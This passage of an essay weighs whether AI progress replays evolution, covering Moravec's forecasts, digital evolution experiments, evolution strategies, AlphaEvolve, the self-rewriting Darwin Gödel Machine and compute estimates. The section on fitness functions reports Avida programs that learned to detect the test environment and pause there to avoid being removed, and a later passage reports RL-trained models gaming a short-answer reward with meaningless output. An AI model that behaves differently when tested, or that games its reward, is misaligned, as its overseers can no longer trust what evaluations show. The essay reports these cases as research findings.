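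- **Free trials.** A company in Wuhan planned to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households from the third quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Robots are more dependable in factories, where the work and the surroundings vary less. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, a Figure robot moved over 90,000 metal parts into position for welding, or about one every 50 seconds of operation.

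These robots do not fit any of Moravec's generations. They lack the reliability he expected of the first, yet they use methods he expected only in the third, such as imitation and practice in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that controls the robot's whole body and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and then in simulation. Engineers thus began with recordings of people, without first building a robot as capable as a lizard or a mouse.

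*π0.5* (2025), an account by the robotics company Physical Intelligence of one of its control systems, identifies generalisation, rather than skilled movement, as the biggest challenge. A robot may fold laundry well in the laboratory and still fail at a simple task in a new home, because the objects and their places are different. Lizards and mice cope with unfamiliar places all the time.

### Mathematics before housework

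The order in which abilities appear is a better test of whether technology replays evolution than the speed at which they appear. Our ancestors could see and move for hundreds of millions of years before anyone did mathematics. In 1991 Moravec estimated that rational thought, as in chess, was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If technology replayed evolution ten million times faster, machines would have taken decades to learn to see and move, and then less than four days to learn to reason.

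Computers gained abilities in nearly the opposite order from nervous systems. By 1965 they could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, robots still took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 2026, AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the best household robots still often failed to make a bed.

Moravec is famous for describing this reversal. He explained that evolution had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them extremely well without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it, so machines caught up sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the idea of a replay. If engineers find evolution's latest achievements easiest, reaching one does not mean they have completed the earlier ones.

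Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals from the bottom up while conventional AI researchers perfected reasoning separately, and the two lines of work to merge in the 2030s. He thought the reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" by then, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit this part of his forecast well.

But Moravec also expected robots to supply the common sense that programs lacked. A medical program in 1991 might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of bicycles or diseases. He thought a program's symbols would depend on a person to give them meaning until a robot's simulator connected them to the physical world. Language models instead acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from human writing, before any such robot existed.

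The prediction was partly right. In his first reply to Hanson, Moravec had criticised McCarthy and other AI pioneers for trying to achieve intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Modern AI uses computing power and data on the enormous scale he thought intuition required, but engineers did not have to collect the knowledge with a series of animal-like robots.

### Designs that evolution cannot reach

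In 1976 McCarthy, the presumed writer of *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, objected to using animals as a guide. Moravec seemed to be recommending neural networks because animals have them. McCarthy replied that animals' mechanisms had to evolve, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". A designer can therefore build machines that no sequence of small, useful mutations could produce.

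The comments also include a practical challenge: if only speed was lacking, a slow computer could still do the job, given time. By Moravec's own estimates, a computer of the day should have been able to analyse a large picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. He had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate the solution. A partial answer is that slow computers slow down research, because a programmer who waits two days for each result can make few attempts. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that people still had to discover the right program.

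Neural networks later became the main method of AI, so animals were a good guide in that case. However, the way engineers train these networks supports the general objection. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, describe backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Its basic form requires an exact return path to every connection, which brains do not appear to have. Researchers have found looser versions that brains might use, so evolution may have reached something similar.

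Moravec agreed with more of this than his talk of recapitulation suggests. He told Sandberg in 1998 that the brain is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", whereas robots have fast processors and can use other designs. He thought specialised programs were much better than neural networks for controlling robots. Figure did the opposite when it replaced hand-written code with a network.

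### Speed, structure and equivalence

In comments published alongside Hanson's, Włodzisław Duch was surprised by how much emphasis Moravec put on speed. Japan's fifth-generation computer project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, and little came of it. Duch considered speed necessary but said an intelligent machine also needs the right structure. That structure is fairly simple for chess, more complex for go, and still more complex for everyday thinking.

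Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He said that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, whereas computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. He also pointed to mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but could drive across the country by 1998, still with only the computing power of an insect.

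The comparison with the mouse supports both men. It suggests that growth can achieve a lot once a suitable structure exists, but the mouse already has that structure, and computers in 1998 did not. The robots' progress is also ambiguous evidence, because their programs improved along with their processors.

The physicist Roger Penrose attacked the idea of equating machines with animal nervous systems when he reviewed Moravec's book *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. Moravec had rated the robot control systems of the time as equal to a spider's nervous system, and Penrose said he would like to see a robot of that size spin a web. A spider's nervous system does only what the spider needs, whereas a general-purpose computer can also perform enormous scientific calculations. A computer that could do everything a spider does would have to be far superior to a spider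 in other respects. Ranking both on one scale is therefore misleading, and Moravec's table of neurons and bits has the same problem.

Penrose's deeper objection was that human thought might depend on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. If so, computers would never achieve genuine understanding or insight, however fast they ran, and premise 5 would be irrelevant. Penrose expected computers to lack insight, and AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence against this as a prediction of what they can do. Whether a machine that proves a new theorem understands it in Penrose's sense is a separate question.

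In April 1998, another commentator proposed spending $20 million to prove sceptics like Penrose wrong. Moravec replied that doing so would take at least hundreds of millions, which nobody would provide, and that he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

### Timing one search by another

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that biological figures cannot tell anyone when AI will arrive. The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky debates invented versions of Moravec and other forecasters. It says that the date depends on three things:

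1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building intelligence
3. how much computing power they need, given what they know.

Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but nobody could plot the others.

Yudkowsky compares computation with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky says they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can perform a billion operations one after another, and some tasks that take a lot of computation for one take little for the other.

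The same objection applies to the search that produced brains. Engineers invent programs and train them in ways that have no counterpart in natural selection, so the evolution anchor cannot be used to predict when they will succeed. Yudkowsky thought such figures were also predictably too high, because people's knowledge grows and they keep finding methods that need less computation. By Moravec's estimate, ordinary PCs had matched the computing power of insect nervous systems in 1999. If engineers usually caught up with nature soon after their hardware did, supercomputers should have been much better than they were at matching a spider's vision and agility.

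The comparison with electricity goes slightly too far. If a brain performs 10^14 operations a second, then that much computation is enough for at least one intelligent design, so the best design needs no more than that. Yudkowsky would accept this, since the essay argues that a well-designed mind could run on less. But this limit can't be used to predict when someone will find the design, and the claim that technology replays evolution at a fixed speed requires such a prediction.

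Moravec's expectation of AI around 2020 was nonetheless more accurate than this criticism would suggest, since machines that solve famous mathematical problems arrived only a few years later. But one approximately correct date is weak evidence for his method, especially when the robots he expected to come first are late.

### Several kinds of brain

Biologists also doubt that evolution climbed a single ladder for engineers to follow. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, classify brains by how information flows through them rather than by size. They identify five types:

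- **Decentralised:** a network without a brain, as in jellyfish, where nearby cells coordinate the body locally.
- **Centralised:** a simple brain, as in flatworms, that combines the senses and sends commands outward.
- **Recurrent:** a brain with feedback loops, as in insects, which can keep information active and relate events at different times.
- **Laminated:** several interacting systems of loops, as in vertebrates and octopuses, which can process the same information in different ways at once.
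- **Reflective:** a brain that can represent and change its own flow of information, as in humans.

The types build on one another. Feedback, for example, is useful only in a network that already has a centre. Barron and colleagues call the changes "cumulative but not progressive" and describe the result as a tree rather than a stack with humans at the top. Each type has drawbacks. A nematode survives damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain, and a bee learns its surroundings in a few short flights. Barron adds in the study's press release, Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, that a bee is fully functional as soon as its wings dry.

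Moravec's lizard, mouse and monkey all have laminated brains, so his first three generations are steps within one type. Neuron counts do not show where one type ends and another begins. Computers also do not follow the sequence. Barron and colleagues note that an ordinary computer can already change its own program, which computer scientists call reflection, although programmers rarely use this ability. Computers therefore had a basic form of reflection, the last feature in the sequence, decades before they could recognise a cup.

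This ability in a computer is much simpler than human reflection. The classification is also one of several that biologists have proposed. Barron and colleagues suggest that evolution made these changes mainly to save energy. Feedback, for example, lets a small network do over time what would otherwise take a larger one. Engineers with cheap electricity may have no reason to make the changes in the same order.

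Brains and machines do sometimes arrive at the same solution. Solé and Seoane report that networks trained to recognise objects developed units whose activity matched that of neurons in the human visual system, although nobody had designed them to. Computer chips and brains also share a pattern of wiring. If a network is divided into blocks of N elements, the number of connections C that leave a block follows

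C = k × N^p,

where k is the average number of connections per element and p is a number between 0 and 1. In both the nematode and the human cortex, p is close to the value expected for an efficient hierarchical network. Solé and Seoane attribute such similarities to common constraints, such as the cost of wiring or the structure of images. This supports copying from biology, as Moravec recommended, but two designers who face the same constraint can reach the same answer by different routes.

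Solé and Seoane also list human abilities that they thought machines largely lacked in 2022, including language, imagining the future, reading other minds and learning from others. They suggested that artificial minds might have to evolve some of these through social interaction. In experiments by the AI researcher Luc Steels, robots developed their own words and grammar by talking to one another about what they saw. Language models became fluent without evolving language this way, and before household robots became dependable. Their fluency is progress for premise 5, but it doesn't match a point in animal evolution from which we could estimate how much is left.

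## What happens when evolution is run on computers

Researchers have also tried to repeat evolution more literally, by running variation and selection in software. They choose the starting material and the fitness function, and they can count the trials. These experiments come closest to a direct test of premise 3, that an engineering trial achieves at least as much as an evolutionary one.

### Programs that copy themselves

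Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor, 50 instructions long, that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. A program earned extra running time if it performed any of nine logical functions. The simplest doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree, which takes at least five uses of the only logical instruction available.

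EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Each population tested about 12 million different genomes on average, so there was one success for every 27 million genomes tested. There are 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

The team then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved EQU, even though they tested more genomes than the populations in the first experiment, about 21 million each. The two experiments differ in the same way as the lock whose switches click one by one and the lock that gives no sign until every switch is right. However, no single simpler function was essential. When the team stopped rewarding one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% in the first experiment.

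Some populations also evolved EQU by way of a harmful mutation. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that genome, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way. This route works when the second mutation follows almost at once, which becomes very unlikely if a function needs several harmful mutations in a row.

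Lenski and colleagues also wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU themselves. They do not say how many attempts it took, but presumably far fewer than 27 million. Premise 3 holds by a wide margin on this problem. But the programmers already understood what EQU was and how to build it, and nobody understands general intelligence that well.

### Fitness functions taken literally

In 2018 the AI researcher Joel Lehman and many colleagues published a collection of surprises from experiments like these. Karl Sims had selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would walk, but some evolved tall, stiff bodies and gained speed by falling over. In Avida, Charles Ofria tried to remove mutations that made programs copy themselves faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, and so avoided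 removal.

The collection can't show how often this happens, because people contributed their most memorable cases. But an engineer who finds such a result has to change the fitness function and run the search again, which partly wastes the earlier trials. A more efficient search does not prevent this and may reach the unwanted solution sooner.

### Evolving a method of learning

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues used evolution for the harder task of producing a complete machine-learning algorithm. Each program had three parts, all empty at the start: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions, which came from a list of 65 high-school-level mathematical operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. The list contained no derivatives, so any gradient calculation would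 have to evolve from the listed operations.

In each cycle, the software picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, mutated the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. The fitness function measured how accurately a program could tell apart two kinds of small image, such as images of two classes of object. The main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, one experiment tested roughly 10^13 programs.

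The best program learned to classify images with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7% for a linear method. It contained several techniques researchers already knew, such as scaling each gradient to a standard length.

A smaller experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the fitness function. Real and colleagues restricted programs to the operations a small neural network needs, and scored them on how well they imitated such a network. When the target was a single network, the evolved program had that network's connection strengths written into its code. When there were many different targets, no fixed set of numbers could fit them all, and the evolved program learned the strengths by backpropagation.

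The team measured how rare good programs were by generating programs at random. For the easiest problem, one random program in 10^7 was good enough, and evolution was only five times as efficient as random search. For harder problems, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. On these, evolution was tens of thousands of times faster than random search, according to Real and Liang's (2020) blog post about the work, *AutoML-Zero*. This supports Baum's view that evolution is efficient because it keeps and improves good designs, and suggests that evolution's advantage grows with the difficulty of the problem.

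The engineers also removed some of the waste that nature cannot avoid. Before testing a program in full, the software ran it briefly and, if its output matched that of an earlier program, reused the earlier score. This made the search four times as fast. Stopping the tests of weak programs early gave another factor of five. Together, the two changes made the search 20 times as fast, a gain of a little over one order of magnitude, whereas Shulman and Bostrom thought a rerun of evolution might need a gain of thirty orders of magnitude.

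### What a gradient adds

Backpropagation calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in the strength of each connection would alter the error. Selection lacks this information.

Randomly changing the connections in a network that has a billion of them, then scoring the result, yields one number. Measuring the effect of each connection separately would take a billion more trials. Backpropagation calculates all billion effects using about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network.

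The difference can also be measured in bits. Suppose a network has to recognise a thousand handwritten digits. Each correct answer is one of ten digits, or about 3.3 bits, so the thousand answers contain up to 3,300 bits. If selection is based only on the number of correct answers, there are 1,001 possible scores, which provide at most ten bits. Gradient learning compares the network's output with each answer separately and can use all 3,300 bits. Natural selection is closer to the first case, because an animal's number of surviving offspring combines the effects of everything it did well or badly.

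Evolution strategies are a family of methods that estimate a helpful direction from scores alone. The version used on large networks works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the network and add small random changes, ε₁ to ε_N, to their connection strengths.
2. Score each copy, and convert the scores into values Z₁ to Z_N that show how far each one lies above or below the average.
3. Move the original strengths θ towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

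θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)/N,

where α sets the size of the step.

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks this way to play games and control simulated bodies. The results were about as good as those of reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. But the method used populations of 10,000 and needed more trials than reinforcement learning did, according to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). For years nobody applied it to all the connections of a large language model, because the search space seemed far too big. Thirty random changes to seven billion connection strengths capture, on average, only about four billionths of the gradient's squared length.

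Qiu and colleagues used evolution, with populations of 30, to improve language models that companies had already trained on text. The models had between half a billion and eight billion connection strengths. The fitness function was success at a number puzzle, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). Evolution raised the success rate of one model with three billion connection strengths from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 32.5%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 for reinforcement learning with the same number of evaluations.

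This is consistent with the count of bits. In the puzzle, reinforcement learning also receives only one score for a whole answer. The score doesn't show which words deserve the credit, and there is no list of correct words to learn from, so reinforcement learning loses its usual advantage over selection. The small population is harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in the space of connection strengths may matter once a model has learned from text. If so, random changes in the other directions do little harm.

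Evolution strategies also behaved better when the fitness function was incomplete. In a second test, the researchers rewarded models only for giving short answers. Without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, some of the models trained by reinforcement learning began to answer in short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolved models did not do this in runs of 1,000 rounds (30,000 trials). This may be because the method favours solutions that still score well after small random changes, and tricks often stop scoring well after such changes.

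These results are on narrow tasks. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) studies whether models trained this way solve more problems when given several attempts. It describes the method more cautiously, as competitive with reinforcement learning in mathematics and other domains. Where correct answers provide a gradient, selection still learns far less from each trial than gradient training does.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

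Selection needs only a score, so it can improve things that have no gradient, such as ordinary computer code. The difficulty is that most random changes to code break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces random mutation with suggestions from language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a fitness function that a computer can calculate.
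2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with other programs that may offer useful ideas.
3. A language model receives these programs, their scores and any background material, and writes changes to the parent.
4. The system runs the changed program, first on easy tests and then on harder ones.
5. It stores the program with its scores. The database keeps different kinds of program, so that one early success does not crowd out the rest.

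The third step changes the search the most. In AutoML-Zero, a program could use 58 operations in its main parts, and each operation typically needed about three memory addresses out of roughly ten, giving about 58,000 possible instructions. If an improvement requires three particular instructions at once, a random mutation has about a 1 in 2 × 10^14 chance of producing them, so even 10^13 programs would probably not include the improvement. A language model can write all three in one attempt because programmers have often used them together. It can also read the scores of earlier attempts and respond to them, whereas mutations in animals are not guided by the results of earlier mutations.

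The best comparison for AlphaEvolve's number of trials is FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company that also used language models. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from small models to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands from much more capable models to evolve programs of hundreds of lines. Better suggestions therefore seem to have reduced the number of trials about a thousandfold, although the systems differ in other ways too.

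The saving in computation may be much smaller. FunSearch could spend up to 20 minutes on each program, so a million programs would take at most 330,000 processor hours. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours on each, so a thousand programs could take 100,000. Many of AlphaEvolve's programs are themselves searches. For some mathematical problems, each program had 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. If it checked a thousand constructions a second, it would test a million, and a few thousand such programs would test billions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study of AlphaEvolve, presents this as a strength, because the expensive language model designs the strategy and ordinary processors carry it out cheaply.

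AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also works recursively on larger matrices needed 49 and was 56 years old. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a faster way to run one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to generate variations, so it slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on.

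Selection still contributed a great deal. The matrix result took 15 successive mutations. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model. So far, good suggestions have reduced the number of generations a search needs but not eliminated them.

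Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open-source, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied the approach to how many ones a matrix can contain without including certain patterns, using a language model with no special training on the problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites four more systems from February and March 2026, two of them for writing fast code for computer chips.

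All these systems need a problem whose solutions are easy to check, and they depend on the ideas the model can supply. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can limit progress in broader scientific fields, and had the system research the subject before writing code. METR's agents had a similar problem, producing hundreds of variants that mostly adjusted a few settings.

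### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other purposes, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program that makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests.

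The system started with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent examined its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then attempted up to 200 programming tasks, though weak agents attempted far fewer. Every agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

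The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. The useful changes included finer control over editing and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These changes also helped with other language models. With a newer model, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

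The archive helped the search succeed with only eighty agents, a tiny number of trials. Two agents in the line leading to the best one scored worse than their parents, much as some lines in Avida passed through harmful mutations. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. When they used the original agent to write every change, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at producing improvements.

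According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Natural selection cannot favour an animal for what its distant descendants might become.

The table compares the experiments. It shows how many trials each search used, but the numbers cannot be used to rank the methods because a trial means something different in each row.

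| System | Starting material | Fitness function | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | A program that copies itself | Nine logical functions | 1.2 × 10^7 genomes per population | Hardest function in 23 of 50 populations |
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | Accuracy on small images | About 10^13 programs per experiment | Known learning methods |
| Evolution strategies, 2017 | Untrained networks | Scores in games and control tasks | 10,000 per round | Similar to reinforcement learning |
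| Evolution strategies, 2025 | Trained language models | Number puzzles; short answers | 30 per round | Better than reinforcement learning on the puzzles |
| FunSearch | A short function | A mathematical score | Millions | New mathematical constructions |
| AlphaEvolve | A simple working program | A score set by the user | Thousands | New algorithms and constructions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | One coding agent | Programming tasks | 80 agents | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |

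### Why novelty runs out

Evolution in software usually produces improvements for a while and then levels off, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call the ability to keep producing novelty open-endedness, and Zhang and colleagues describe achieving it as a "grand challenge".

Some of the reasons are clear from the experiments. Avida rewarded programs for performing nine functions, and in the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the winning line eventually performed all nine. After that, its programs could still gain by copying themselves more efficiently, but not by evolving new functions. In AutoML-Zero, programs handled one image at a time, so evolution could not find methods that work on many images together. The programs also had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a larger network separately.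 In nature, by contrast, new organisms become predators, prey and competitors of others, so the problems that organisms must solve keep changing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. Another approach is to let a system alter more of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems called Hyperagents as "fully open-ended" because they can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The term refers here to what the systems can change. Only much longer runs could show whether they keep finding anything new, and Zhang and colleagues leave that question open even for their own 80-round search.

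Engineers need simulated evolution to keep producing novelty only until it reaches general intelligence. But if that requires a world full of other evolving agents, engineers cannot use the environments that are easiest to simulate, and rerunning evolution will take more computation.

### Knowledge in the starting material

Human design guided all of these searches. In Avida, people wrote the ancestor program and chose rewards that led step by step to EQU. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs, but Real and colleagues gave each one a part for predicting and a part for learning. They acknowledge that such choices limit what evolution can find. For the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve started from a working program that used a standard gradient method. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language model, and its inventors say that the model's abilities limit what the system can achieve.

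AutoML-Zero, the experiment that used the least human knowledge, ran the most trials and produced the simplest results. It tested about 10^13 programs and arrived at small neural networks, and Real and Liang wrote that it had not yet evolved any fundamentally new algorithm. The searches that produced valuable new results relied on models trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

The number of trials doesn't include the computation used for that learning. If a processor core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, the five-day AutoML-Zero experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. By the estimate mentioned earlier, training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 500,000 times as much. A company can spread this computation over everything else it uses the model for, so engineers still gain a great deal from the model. But somebody has to train it before a search that needs only a few thousand trials can begin.

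This supports the argument from problem difficulty, under which engineers can use whatever knowledge they have. The newer systems show that such knowledge can replace very large numbers of trials. They offer much less support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, in which intelligence is supposed to come from search alone. Human writing is a product of the intelligence that evolution took so long to reach, so a search that starts from it skips what a rerun of evolution would have to achieve by itself.

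## How the AI systems of 2026 were reached

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from language models that AI companies had already trained. The companies wrote a learning program, ran it on an enormous amount of human writing, and then had the model practise on problems. This process did not simulate evolution. Comparing the work it took with the work evolution did gives a check on premise 3 that nobody could make in 1998.

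### How companies make a leading model

The work has four stages:

1. **Choosing a design.** Most leading language models are versions of the transformer, a neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It predicts the next piece of a text by calculating how much each earlier piece matters. Researchers have since improved it by trial and error. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, list changes to how training adjusts the connections, how it sets their starting values and how the network keeps track of word order.
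2. **Pretraining.** The network reads text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections to make the correct token more probable.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants, among other things.
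4. **Adding a harness.** Engineers connect the model to software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

The usual measure of pretraining is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over a long text, and a lower value means better predictions.

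Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, which means training a predictor on a very large body of data. But reinforcement learning can also make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The two views are compatible, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that earn a reward, so it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

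By late 2026 these systems could do original research. They had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and were speeding up the development of AI itself. A METR investigation of Anthropic, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR concluded that AI's contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, but it redacted its evidence for this.

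### Which stage corresponds to evolution

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain then learns for a few decades. Researchers disagree about how the stages of AI training correspond to these two processes.

One answer is that pretraining plays the part of evolution. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described pretraining as an outer loop of learning, and the model's use of examples in a user's request as an inner loop. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly described pretraining in an October 2025 interview as a crude substitute for evolution, because it gives a model the starting point that an animal gets from its genes.

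The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had argued for a different answer in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, just as evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm. On this view, the training program corresponds to the genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the research community that keeps revising the program to evolution.

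Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects both comparisons. He holds that animals learn from the consequences of their own actions, and that nothing in nature resembles training on examples of the correct output.

A rough count of computation favours Byrnes. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. The largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times as much but a minute fraction of evolution's total. The comparison with a lifetime is weaker when measured in words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 150 million in 20 years, whereas Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens of pretraining data for large models, over a million times as much.

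Engineers should compare the evolution anchor with the computation in a training run if pretraining corresponds to evolution, or with all the research that led to the training program if Byrnes is right.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is 2 × 10^14 times as large. The anchor's nematodes would take about 50 seconds to do as much computation as the whole training run.

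Training runs larger than Grok 4's may exist, since Grok 4 dates from 2025 and companies often keep their figures secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth would leave the largest run 13.6 orders of magnitude short of 10^41 FLOP, and a run would reach that figure about 20 years after Grok 4.

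A single run leaves out the search that came before it, but even generous additions do not close the gap:

- **Better methods.** Cotra defined the anchor in terms of the methods of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year, Grok 4 had 3^5, or 243, times as much benefit from each FLOP as a model of 2020 would have had.
- **Experiments and competitors.** OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Suppose that a hundred developers had each matched Grok 4's run and spent ten times as much in total. Adding earlier years at fivefold growth raises the sum by only a quarter.
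- **Researchers' brains.** If 100,000 researchers had worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years, their brains would have performed 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

| What the estimate covers | Total | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14.3 |
| The same run, converted to the methods of 2020 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 11.9 |
| Runs and experiments of 100 such developers | 6 × 10^29 FLOP | 11.2 |
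| The brains of 100,000 researchers over ten years | 7 × 10^27 FLOP | 13.1 |

The last three rows use invented round numbers, but even if any one of them were off by a factor of a thousand, the gap would still be at least eight orders of magnitude. If engineers and evolution did comparable work, engineers did it with far less computation.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 report used such comparisons to estimate when AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's would arrive. Her 2022 follow-up, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives her original estimates as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In the update, she moved the 15% estimate to 2030, raised the probability for 2036 to 35%, and moved the median to about 2040. By November 2026 she was writing that if the speed-up in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence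 within a year.

Scott Alexander explained the report to general readers in 2022. Four years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he asked what had gone wrong with it. He thought Cotra had been right about most things, including the importance of computing power and the huge growth in spending on it, but had badly underestimated how fast researchers would find more efficient methods.

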